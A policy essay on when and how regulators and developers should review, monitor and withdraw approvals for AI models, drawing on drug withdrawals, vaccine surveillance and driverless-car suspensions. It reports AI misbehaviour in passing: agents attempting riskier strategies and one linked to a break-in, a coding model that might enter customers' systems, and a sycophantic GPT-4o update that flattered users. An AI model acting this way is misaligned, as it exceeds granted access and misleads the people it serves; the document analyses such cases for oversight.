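The AI Act requires providers to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider specified them in advance, which is similar to the FDA's plans. General-purpose models fall under separate rules. Under the European Commission's guidelines, another company that modifies such a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

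The amount of computing used in training is a convenient measure, but it misses changes that need no training. A developer can give the same model new tools, such as a web browser or a customer's passwords. It can write new *scaffolding*, the software that breaks a job into steps, stores notes and calls the model repeatedly. It can also let the model work on its own for two days when its tests lasted an hour. SB 53 refers to a modified version of the model, so a company could reasonably conclude that none of these changes counts. The AI Act's definition for high-risk systems applies to the whole system and could include them. The EU code is clearest because it lists new tools and more computing while the model runs as examples of grounds for updating a Model Report.

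In OpenAI's experiment, the hundredfold difference in attacks on infrastructure came from instructions and surrounding software, so a company could undo most of the protection without changing the model. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's safety case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and scaffolding.

Running a model for longer adds risk even if it behaves the same way every hour. If the chance of unauthorised access is one in 10,000 per hour, it is about one in 200 over two days. The hourly risk may also rise as a model gets stuck. OpenAI found that some of its agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they spent more effort reasoning. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A test of short, solvable tasks would have missed this behaviour.

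An approval for the coding model should therefore list the tools, permissions and running time that the company tested, and treat anything beyond them as a change. The company could plan some extensions in advance, for example by allowing four-hour runs once the model had run a set number of four-hour test jobs, some of them impossible, without entering another system. Access to the open internet would need a new decision, because the January tests took place inside a closed network.

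## How often to review and how much evidence should change a decision

An approval needs review dates as well as triggers. Developers and legislators have mostly set these dates between three months and a year apart. Choosing such an interval implies an assumption about how harmful a wrong decision would be, which a simple calculation makes explicit.

### The cheapest interval

Suppose that each review costs $C$, that a sound risk assessment becomes wrong $r$ times a year on average, and that each year of relying on a wrong one costs $L$. If a company reviews every $T$ years, it spends $C/T$ a year on reviews. An assessment can go wrong at any point between two reviews, so on average it stays wrong for half the interval before the next review corrects it. Each such error costs $LT/2$, and there are $r$ of them a year. The total yearly cost is about

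$$K(T)=\frac{C}{T}+\frac{rLT}{2}.$$

A longer interval reduces the first term and raises the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative, $-C/T^2+rL/2$, equals zero, which gives

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{rL}}.$$

For the coding model, suppose a review costs $2 million, the assessment goes wrong once every two years ($r=0.5$), and a wrong assessment costs $40 million a year, which could represent a 1% yearly chance of a $4 billion accident. The best interval between reviews is then $\sqrt{0.2}\approx 0.45$ years, or about 5.4 months, and the total cost is $8.9 million a year, half of it for reviews.

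If $r$ doubles to once a year, the interval falls to 3.8 months. Because of the square root, the company would need to halve the interval only if the assessment went wrong four times as often.

The exact interval matters little. At the original rate, reviewing every three months costs $10.5 million a year, every six months $9 million, and once a year $12 million. The estimate of $L$ matters more, and it is the hardest to make. With the same $C$ and $r$, a company that reviews once a year implicitly assumes that a wrong assessment costs only $8 million a year, while one that reviews quarterly assumes $128 million. Much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people other than its developer. If the company counted only a tenth of the $40 million, the formula would give an interval of 17 months. This is a good reason not to let the company choose the interval alone.

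The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The assessment rarely goes wrong more than once between reviews. Without this approximation the best interval is about 5.8 months.
- The rate $r$ is constant. If attackers find most weaknesses soon after launch, the first reviews should come closer together than later ones.
- Every review finds the error. If each review has only an even chance of finding it, the average error lasts three times as long and the best interval falls to 3.1 months. (More reviews don't help if they all miss it for the same reason.)
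- Nothing else reveals the error. If triggers catch half of all errors at once, the reviews can be 7.6 months apart.
- The company acts on the day of the review. Each month of delay costs another $1.7 million a year, whatever the interval.

### What faster progress does to the interval

If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, it grows about 1.8-fold in 3 months, 3.2-fold in 6 months and 10-fold in 12 months. It grows 2.8-fold over the 5.4-month interval.

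Risk need not grow at the same rate as a model's time horizon. For an attack that would take a human expert 16 hours, METR's curve for the chance of success, with the steepness $\beta$ set to 1, rises from 6% to 11% when the horizon doubles from one hour to two. The chance rises from 33% to 50% when the horizon doubles from 8 hours to 16, but only from 89% to 94% when it doubles from 128 hours to 256. An attack that succeeds in a test causes real damage only if somebody attempts it, the safeguards fail and the target is still vulnerable. Defenders also use the better models to fix their systems.

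The horizon is also an uneven measure of ability, because Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. The possible 2.3-fold error in the horizons that ErnestScribbler calculated equals more than four months of progress at the current rate, so a company could be wrong by that much about when a model crosses a threshold.

The interval formula should therefore account for faster progress through its effect on $r$. If capability doubles in half the time, a company must halve its review interval to keep capability growth between reviews the same. But if the faster progress doubles $r$, the formula's optimal interval shortens by only 29%. A company that doesn't know how capability translates into risk has reason to choose the shorter of the two intervals.

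### What a clean record proves

By July the coding model has completed 200,000 jobs, and nobody has reported a break-in. The $3/n$ bound, used earlier for events not yet observed, is known as the *rule of three* and works well once $n$ exceeds 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication.

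The upper bound for the coding model is 1.5 break-ins per 100,000 jobs. If customers run ten million jobs next year, the clean record is compatible with as many as 150 break-ins.

When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many people they followed for how long. If the company's monitors catch only one break-in in ten, there could be 1,500 next year. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes how drug-safety staff sometimes allow for missing reports by multiplying the cases they have by up to ten, but that can't help here because there are no cases to multiply.

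The jobs may also be less independent than they look. Suppose that 50 customers ran 4,000 jobs each. Jobs for one customer share a network, a set of passwords and a style of instruction, so if one is safe the others probably are too. A standard correction for $m$ jobs per customer, with correlation $\rho$ between them, is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between jobs from the same customer is only 0.01, the 200,000 jobs carry about as much information as 4,900 independent ones, and the bound is 41 times weaker. If all of a customer's jobs have the same outcome, the company has only 50 independent observations, and up to 6% of customers could have a setup in which the model breaks out.

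Zero incidents is often not a realistic result. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a post-approval safety study of a painkiller, with a planned 1,250 patients. If none had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 of these patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, human attackers will break into some of the coding model's customers' systems, and the company needs to know how many break-ins to expect without the model.

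*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that analysts who use an upper bound instead of an estimate, in order to be cautious, can make worse decisions. For example, if the company releases a repaired version that has completed only 2,000 jobs, the repaired version's bound will be 100 times higher than the old version's, even if the repair made it safer. If the company compared the bounds, it would keep the old version.

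The paper recommends starting from a *prior*, an explicit estimate based on everything known beforehand, and updating it with the new data. Even priors meant to express no opinion require a choice, because three common ones give best estimates of 50, 25 and zero break-ins in next year's ten million jobs. The January tests are a better starting point. If the company judges them equivalent to two break-ins in 20,000 real jobs, the updated rate is $2/220{,}000$, which means about 91 break-ins next year.

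### The price of looking often

Frequent checks bring their own errors. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and a company that tests its growing pile of data again and again gives chance more opportunities. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how fast this adds up for equally spaced looks, and how strict each look must be to keep the overall risk at 5%:

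| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm, each look at 5% | Corrected level for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Five looks at the same growing set of data produce one less often, because each look reuses the earlier data. With fifty looks, or about a year of weekly checks, the chance is 32%, and if the looks continue forever, a false alarm is certain.

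Pocock applied the correction to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, the difference in tumour shrinkage passed the usual 5% test but not the corrected one, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive. He also surveyed 40 cancer trials. Researchers had looked at the results early in 33 of them, and more than half of the trials for which he got an answer had no rule for when to stop.

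Trial designers can also spread the permitted error unevenly across the looks. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the common designs for five looks. Peto's limits require a p-value below 0.1% at the first four looks and allow 5% at the last. O'Brien and Fleming's limits start very strict and relax to about 4%. A later method, *alpha spending*, sets how much of the 5% researchers may use by the time they have a given share of the data, so they can change the dates of the looks. Under such a plan, a Brazilian trial of clot removal after strokes stopped at its first look, with 174 of 690 planned patients followed up, because the benefit was already clear.

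Vaccine monitoring is closer to the AI case, since it begins after approval. In 2005 the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, adopted *rapid cycle analysis*, in which researchers test incoming health records at short intervals. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that they first tried the method on old data, adding it one week at a time. The method readily found the link between a rotavirus vaccine and a dangerous bowel blockage.

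The statistical test is based on one that Abraham Wald described in 1945. It compares how well the data fit a higher-than-normal risk with how well they fit a normal one, and raises an alarm when the ratio crosses a limit. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* says that the early data allow little correction for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so researchers should follow an alarm with a larger study. An AI company could likewise make its monthly test cheap and quick if an alarm leads to a proper review rather than straight to withdrawal.

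Most of these corrections assume a planned end, which a deployed model doesn't have. Newer *anytime-valid* methods remove that assumption. They work like a series of bets in which you start with $1 and bet against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If it is true, your chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however often you check your winnings, so reaching $20 can serve as the alarm.

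*Who Drifted* (2026) evaluated an anytime-valid test on systems in which one language model grades another's answers. On data with no real change, the usual rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other. The anytime-valid test stayed within its false-alarm limit and still caught between 83% and 100% of real changes in the grader. Replacing a model creates another problem, because the guarantee for a threshold set on the old version doesn't carry over to the new one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes a single alarm for the whole deployment, which divides the permitted risk of a false alarm between monitoring and the recalibration for each new version.

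### Why severe harm justifies more false alarms

The 5% convention suits a trial designed to show a benefit, where a false positive puts a useless drug on the market. In a test for harm, a false positive leads to an unnecessary review, and missing a real problem may do far more harm. Limits that are very strict at first suit this kind of test poorly because they delay action when a fault appears early.

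Return to the coding model, with three months to go before the next review. If its assessment is wrong, waiting will cost $40 million × 0.25, or $10 million. An early review costs $2 million, so it is worthwhile once the chance that the assessment is wrong exceeds

$$\frac{2}{10}=20\%.$$

If a wrong assessment costs $400 million a year, the company should act at 2%. It should then expect that 49 of every 50 reviews held at that level of suspicion will find nothing, and still hold them. (These are probabilities that the assessment is wrong, which a significance level does not measure.)

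Drug trials already treat safety differently. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of atabecestat, a drug intended to prevent Alzheimer's disease. The trial had no formal plan for early tests of the drug's benefit, but the sponsor ended it after 557 of a planned 1,650 participants had joined because some showed signs of serious liver injury. The data later showed that the drug had also worsened participants' thinking.

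But a regulator cannot keep lowering the threshold indefinitely. After dozens of reviews that found nothing, staff may start to treat the next one as a formality, and each suspension deprives customers of a useful model. The regulator could match the response to the evidence, with a low threshold for a quick check, a higher one for cutting network access and the highest for ending the approval.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

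The interval formula assumes that a review can correct a wrong decision. Once a company publishes a model's weights, no later review can bring them back, so the question becomes whether to delay the decision to publish.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for land. A government can build on a wild valley now or later, but it can't restore it afterwards. If the government will learn more about the valley's value in the meantime, waiting has an *option value* because the government can use what it learns. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment in a factory.

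Suppose that publishing a model's weights today brings $30 million in benefits this year. From next year on, the release will be worth a further $100 million if misuse stays rare, which has an 80% chance, and will do $300 million of damage if misuse is common. The expected later value is

$$0.8\times100-0.2\times300=20,$$

so publishing now is worth $50 million in total, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would approve it. If the company waits a year and finds out which case holds, it loses the first $30 million but publishes only in the good case, for an expected value of $0.8\times100=80$ million. Waiting is better by $30 million.

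The option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning, here $80-20=60$ million. If publishing now brought more than $60 million in the first year, the company should go ahead despite the risk. An irreversible action needs a larger benefit to justify it than a reversible one, but it can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended this point against a critic in *Quasi-Option Value*.

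They also accepted an important exception to the argument for waiting, which assumes that the information will arrive whether or not anyone acts. An oil company may have to drill to learn whether there is oil, and the need for information is then a reason to do some drilling. The strength of that reason depends on how quickly the first wells settle the question. Researchers can study many kinds of AI misuse before release by testing the model themselves, but they can learn how ordinary customers will use it only by giving some of them access. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, a pilot costs less than full deployment and gives the firm information it would not get by waiting, while leaving the larger decision open. A developer can also keep that decision open by running a pilot on its own servers, but it may not be able to if it releases the weights to a small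 group, since any member could copy them.

Health economists have turned the same reasoning into a procedure for deciding which treatments to pay for. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four decisions: approve, approve while research continues, allow the treatment only within research, or reject. The first step is to assess whether the treatment is expected to do more good than the same money spent elsewhere. The next steps are to assess whether approval would commit unrecoverable costs, whether more research is worthwhile, whether approval would prevent that research, and whether other uncertainties will soon resolve on their own.

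It can be right to use a treatment only in research even when it looks worthwhile, because approval may make a randomised trial impossible or require a hospital to buy equipment that becomes useless if the decision changes. The procedure can also justify approving a treatment that does not look worthwhile, if only widespread use would reveal what doctors need to know and that knowledge is worth more than the expected loss. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* counts the effort of moving patients to another treatment as part of the burden of reversing an approval.

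A hosted AI model would often qualify for "approval with research", because the developer can cut off access and its use produces data. Published weights, which cannot be recalled, would more often belong in the "only in research" category. A hosted model can also become hard to withdraw as hospitals or banks rebuild their work around it, so a developer should ask for more evidence before allowing a use that customers would find hard to give up.

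Starting and stopping also require different amounts of evidence. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes an older model of technology adoption with two thresholds. The decision-maker adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below the lower one, and pays for more information if it falls between them. The thresholds converge as uncertainty shrinks.

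### A risk estimate with a fixed limit

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to a deployed AI assistant. A hypothetical developer pays a red team to keep testing the safeguards and measures how long the team takes to get past them. The developer combines the results with experts' estimates of how many people would attempt serious harm, how long they would persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do. This gives the expected extra harm per year from the assistant, compared with a world without it.

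The developer sets a maximum, $R_{\max}$, before release and doesn't deploy the assistant if the estimate exceeds it. After release the tests continue, and the assistant may stay in full service only while

$$\hat R(t+g)<R_{\max},$$

where $\hat R(t+g)$ is the risk forecast for the end of a grace period $g$, set at one month in the example. If the forecast reaches the limit, the developer must strengthen the safeguards within that month or, if that fails, restrict access. The rule looks ahead because a developer that waited for the risk itself to cross the limit would exceed it throughout the repair.

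Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards to check whether a month is short enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit because the attackers they modelled need a long time to act.

That delay also limits the time between tests. If the safeguards fail the day after a test and the repair takes a month, the tests can be at most two months apart, however much they cost. The cost formula gave 5.4 months for the coding model, but a developer bound by such a limit would have to use the shorter interval. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, for instance by rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

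Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can allow for this uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values, but if it does so everywhere, the alarm will go off constantly and burden the company for little benefit. A developer could also choose optimistic values to keep a profitable model in service, so someone outside the company should check them. The method also doesn't cover harms that unfold within days of a safeguard's failure, because a one-month repair would come too late. The paper leaves that problem open.

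## Withdrawing an approval

When a review finds that an approval was wrong, the product stays in use until somebody ends or narrows the approval, and that can take much longer than the review. In May 2021 the FDA learned that patients taking Pepaxto, a cancer drug it had approved ten weeks earlier, seemed to be dying sooner than patients on another treatment. It did not formally withdraw the approval until February 2024.

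### The record for cancer drugs

The FDA's first six withdrawals of cancer approvals took place between November 2011 and October 2013, according to *Withdrawn*, the agency's own list. There were none for more than six years, and then the other 25 came between February 2020 and November 2024. Kaltenboeck and colleagues place those 25 after 2021, but the list shows that they began earlier.

Withdrawals have also become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years for 1992–2013 to 3.2 years for 2014–2024. The 2024 cutoff exaggerates this fall, as it does for conversions, but the dates on the FDA's list also suggest a real change. Two of the nine withdrawn uses approved before 2014 lasted less than five years, compared with 17 of the 22 approved since then.

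Many patients took the drugs even when approvals were withdrawn faster. RAPS's *Study* describes research on five cancer uses that the FDA approved early and later withdrew after negative trials. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 46 months, during which the drugs made up about a quarter of the treatments patients started.

Some doctors stop prescribing a drug before the regulator acts. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) covers four withdrawn uses of cancer drugs. The drugs stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could legally keep prescribing them for the withdrawn uses. Formal withdrawal came between 1 and 47 months after the negative results. According to The ASCO Post's *Patterns in Oncology Drug Use After Accelerated Approval Is Withdrawn*, breast cancer use of one of the drugs, atezolizumab, rose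 by 16 patients per million before the results were published and fell by 28 per million afterwards.

The study could not separate doctors' own judgement from insurers' refusals to pay, and it covered only commercially insured patients. Still, it suggests that publishing a bad result has some of the same effect as withdrawing an approval. For an AI model, publication would have this effect only on customers who want a safe product, and a criminal who read that the model's safeguards had failed would have more reason to use it.

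### When the company appeals

Most companies give up a cancer approval when the FDA asks. By April 2026 companies had appealed against only three proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues report. In all three cases a committee of outside advisers had already voted against the drug:

| Drug and use | Advisers' vote | FDA's proposal | Final decision | Months from proposal | Months from vote |
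|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | 12–1, July 2010 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 | 16 |
| Makena, premature birth | 9–7, October 2019 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 | 41 |
| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | 14–2, September 2022 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 | 17 |

The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 because it seemed to delay tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Its maker, Genentech, asked for a hearing, where advisers voted 6–0 for withdrawal, according to R&D World. The FDA commissioner then took almost five months to withdraw the approval (Karst 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

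The Washington Times (2011) reported that many patients said the drug was keeping them alive. A patient whose cancer is stable can't tell whether it would have been stable without the drug. Only a comparison of groups could settle the question, and the comparisons didn't support the patients' claim. The patients still understandably fought the decision. Avastin stayed on the market for other cancers, so the FDA's withdrawal of its endorsement didn't make the drug unavailable.

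In Makena's trial, 11.0% of women who took the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. The advisers still split almost evenly. Makena was the only approved drug for preventing premature birth, and its sellers argued that it might help particular groups of women. This kind of argument is hard to settle because a company can always propose another group that the trial was too small to study.

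The hearing took place two years after the FDA's proposal. When the agency ruled, it refused a request from the seller, Covis, to delay the withdrawal, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA acknowledged that distributors and patients already had some of the drug.

*FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) explains that Pepaxto was the first test of the faster procedure Congress created in 2022. The company gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. Either the commissioner or an official who had no part in the proposal makes the final decision. The process took seven months for Pepaxto, compared with 30 for Makena.

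But the seven months leave out most of the delay. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) gives the earlier history. The company, Oncopeptides, sent in the trial results in May 2021, asked the FDA to withdraw the approval that October, and took back its request in January 2022. It argued that the drug did delay the disease, based on a new analysis that reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group. The agency waited until September for its advisers' vote and another nine months before making its proposal. Measured from the vote, Pepaxto took a month longer than Avastin. Congress had shortened the appeal, but the FDA could still take as long as it liked to begin. (It may have been waiting for the new law, which passed three months after the vote.)

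Pepaxto had been off the market since October 2021, according to Healio's *FDA withdraws approval for Pepaxto as a multiple myeloma treatment* (2024). If Oncopeptides had continued selling it, patients could have kept taking it throughout the dispute.

The FDA could withdraw Pepaxto's approval without proving that the drug killed people, because the law allows withdrawal when a required trial fails to verify a benefit. The estimated risk of death on Pepaxto was 10% higher than on the other treatment, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 44% higher, so the difference could have been due to chance. If the agency had needed proof of harm, Pepaxto might still be approved. An AI regulator that had to prove harm would face the same problem with a model that had been involved in a few suspicious incidents.

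### Ocaliva and Elevidys

The FDA may also hesitate when a trial fails but other evidence favours the drug. In 2016 it gave accelerated approval to Ocaliva, a drug for the liver disease primary biliary cholangitis. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug were no less likely to die or need a liver transplant than the control group. They did better than untreated patients in ordinary care, but the untreated patients may have been sicker to begin with. Some patients taking Ocaliva also suffered serious liver injuries.

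In 2024 the FDA's advisers voted that the evidence did not support full approval of Ocaliva, and the FDA refused it. But the agency left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data, so doctors could go on prescribing a drug that had failed its test. The FDA asked the maker, Intercept, to withdraw Ocaliva only in 2025, after it found further safety problems, and Intercept agreed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call it an open question whether the drug should have stayed available in the meantime.

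The FDA was unusually lenient with the gene therapy Elevidys before abruptly calling a halt. Anbil (2026) recounts in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that three review teams and two senior officials opposed full approval in June 2024 because the therapy had missed its main goal. The agency approved it anyway, and also allowed its use in patients who could no longer walk.

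In mid-2025, after two of those patients died of liver failure, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of the drug. Parents of boys with Duchenne protested that nobody had consulted them. Ten days later the agency allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk. In November it removed the approval for those who could not, added its strongest type of warning to the label, and required a study of about 200 patients.

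Kaltenboeck and colleagues conclude that the FDA should keep its formal withdrawal procedure, which gives patients a chance to comment. That is reasonable for a drug that merely doesn't work, but seven months of consultation is too long when a drug may be killing people. A regulator needs a separate power to suspend a product at once and hear objections while the suspension is in force. The US health secretary has such a power over drugs that pose an "imminent hazard", and used it in 1977 to stop sales of the diabetes drug phenformin.

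The partial return of Elevidys also suggests that the first halt was too broad. The deaths that prompted it were among patients who could not walk, and a halt for that group alone would have been easier to defend.

### Two drugs in 2026

Drug withdrawals this year show how much the speed of a withdrawal depends on the seller. The drug Tazverik had accelerated approval for two cancers. FDA reported that 18 of the 318 patients taking it in its confirmatory trial had developed new blood cancers by 6 March 2026, while none in the comparison group had. The trial's independent monitors advised stopping the drug immediately, and its maker, Ipsen, announced on 9 March that it was withdrawing it (Ipsen, 2026). The legal formalities took until 22 June, according to IntuitionLabs. IntuitionLabs also lists the withdrawal in April of one cancer use of another drug, Xpovio.

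By contrast, Amgen told the FDA on 28 January that it would not withdraw Tavneos, its drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*. The agency then began formal proceedings. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* alleges that the original application contained untrue statements and that nobody has shown the drug to be effective. The agency has also warned of fatal liver injuries.

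Tavneos never had an accelerated approval, so the faster procedure doesn't apply. Global Genes explains that the drug stays on sale unless Amgen removes it or the commissioner orders its withdrawal. *Amgen makes its case for hearing to keep Tavneos* (Moran, 2026) reports that Amgen was still arguing for a hearing in late July. The European Union revoked its own authorisation in early August, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026).

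### California's driverless cars

California's DMV has moved faster than the FDA, partly because its suspensions take effect before any appeal. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

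The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Its main evidence was the car's video. The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it only the part before the dragging, and that it received the rest on 13 October, after learning about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video.

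The second ground is particularly useful for AI because a regulator investigating an incident will usually depend on logs that the developer holds. A developer that can hide those logs without risking its approval has a strong incentive to do so.

The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take to apply for reinstatement and said it would not restore the permits until the department was satisfied. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the order and later resumed some testing with human drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had regained the permits.

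The DMV had tried a smaller measure first. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Halving the fleet made crashes less frequent but did not change how a car behaved after one.

The California DMV's freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 matched the fault more closely, since it left city streets open and lasts until the company corrects the problem. Fortune reported that one car had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so the DMV acted on dangerous behaviour without waiting for an injury.

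In both cases passengers could take another car. No San Franciscan depended on Cruise the way some families believed they depended on Elevidys, so the DMV faced less pressure to reverse itself.

### Rolling back a hosted model

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a faulty model within days of releasing it. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive decisions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

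The evidence was mostly users' complaints. OpenAI's standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. It later said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even without a good way to measure it.

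This case was easy because OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, still had the previous version and needed nobody's consent. Restoring an earlier version doesn't fix every fault. If attackers find a trick that works on a model's predecessors too, the company has to repair the safeguards or take the service offline.

A rollback also doesn't undo what the model has already done. If the coding model from earlier sections has copied a customer's passwords or planted a flaw in the customer's software, the passwords are still stolen and the flaw is still there after the model is cut off. The company needs logs of everything the model accessed or changed so that customers can change passwords and check code. This cleanup could easily take longer than the rollback.

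### When people depend on a model

OpenAI found GPT-4o itself much harder to retire than the April update. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Later that year, several families sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

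OpenAI had not presented the August removal as a safety measure, so the reversal doesn't show that the company would restore a model it believed to be dangerous. But the users reacted much as the Avastin patients did. People who feel that a product helps them will defend it, and those it has harmed may be fewer or unable to speak for themselves.

Businesses write instructions for a particular model, connect it to their databases and train staff to check its typical mistakes. They may have to repeat all of this work for another model, so developers usually announce retirements well in advance. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models. A safety withdrawal, however, may have to happen the same day.

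The effect on a decision is easy to estimate. Suppose that a wrong risk assessment for the coding model costs $L$ a year, that the company will replace the model in $R$ years anyway, and that making every customer switch now costs $S$ more than letting them switch later. Ignoring other costs, withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the assessment is wrong exceeds

$$p=\frac{S}{LR}.$$

With $L$ at $40 million and six months left, withdrawal avoids at most $20 million of harm. If 500 customers each lose $10,000 by switching early, the company should withdraw the model once it thinks there is a 25% chance that the assessment is wrong. If the customers have built more of their work around the model and would each lose $30,000, the threshold rises to 75%.

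Customers can keep $S$ low by testing a second model before they need it. A narrower restriction also costs less than withdrawing the approval. If removing the model's network access would prevent the same harm and cost customers only $1 million in total, the threshold is 5%.

A company may give harm to outsiders less weight than the formula does, because customers will complain about a withdrawal at once, while the people the withdrawal protects may never know they were at risk.

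### Other restrictions on AI models

Few companies have withdrawn a general-purpose model from customers on safety grounds. In July 2026 OpenAI shut down the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but customers had never had access to it. In most public cases, the company withdrew only one feature or one way of accessing a model.

In November 2025 Google removed Gemma, a family of models with published weights, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma had invented a sexual misconduct accusation against her. Google said it had never meant Gemma to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still use the models through Google's programming interface, and anyone could download the weights.

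Governments have blocked whole services. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI restricted the image feature, and both countries restored access within about three weeks of blocking it, after receiving assurances about safeguards. A government can impose such a block quickly because it needs only local internet providers to cooperate, but users can get around it with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

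The European Commission has a broader power under the AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

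The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments instead of issuing an order. A provider that disobeys an order can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an order to restrict or recall a model. Four months is too short to tell whether the Commission is reluctant to use the power or whether the threat is already making companies more careful.

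According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to take corrective action if a model's risks become unacceptable or may soon do so. This can include restricting the model's use or withdrawing it from the market. The company judges the risks first, so the Commission's power matters most when it disagrees with the company.

### Published weights

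Even by order, the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developer can delete its copy, and a regulator can order websites and cloud companies in its jurisdiction to stop supplying the model. These measures make the model harder to find and may stop law-abiding businesses from using it, but anyone who has the weights can keep using and sharing them.

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. In August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face without giving a reason. Other users had already saved the files, and a copy was soon available on the same site.

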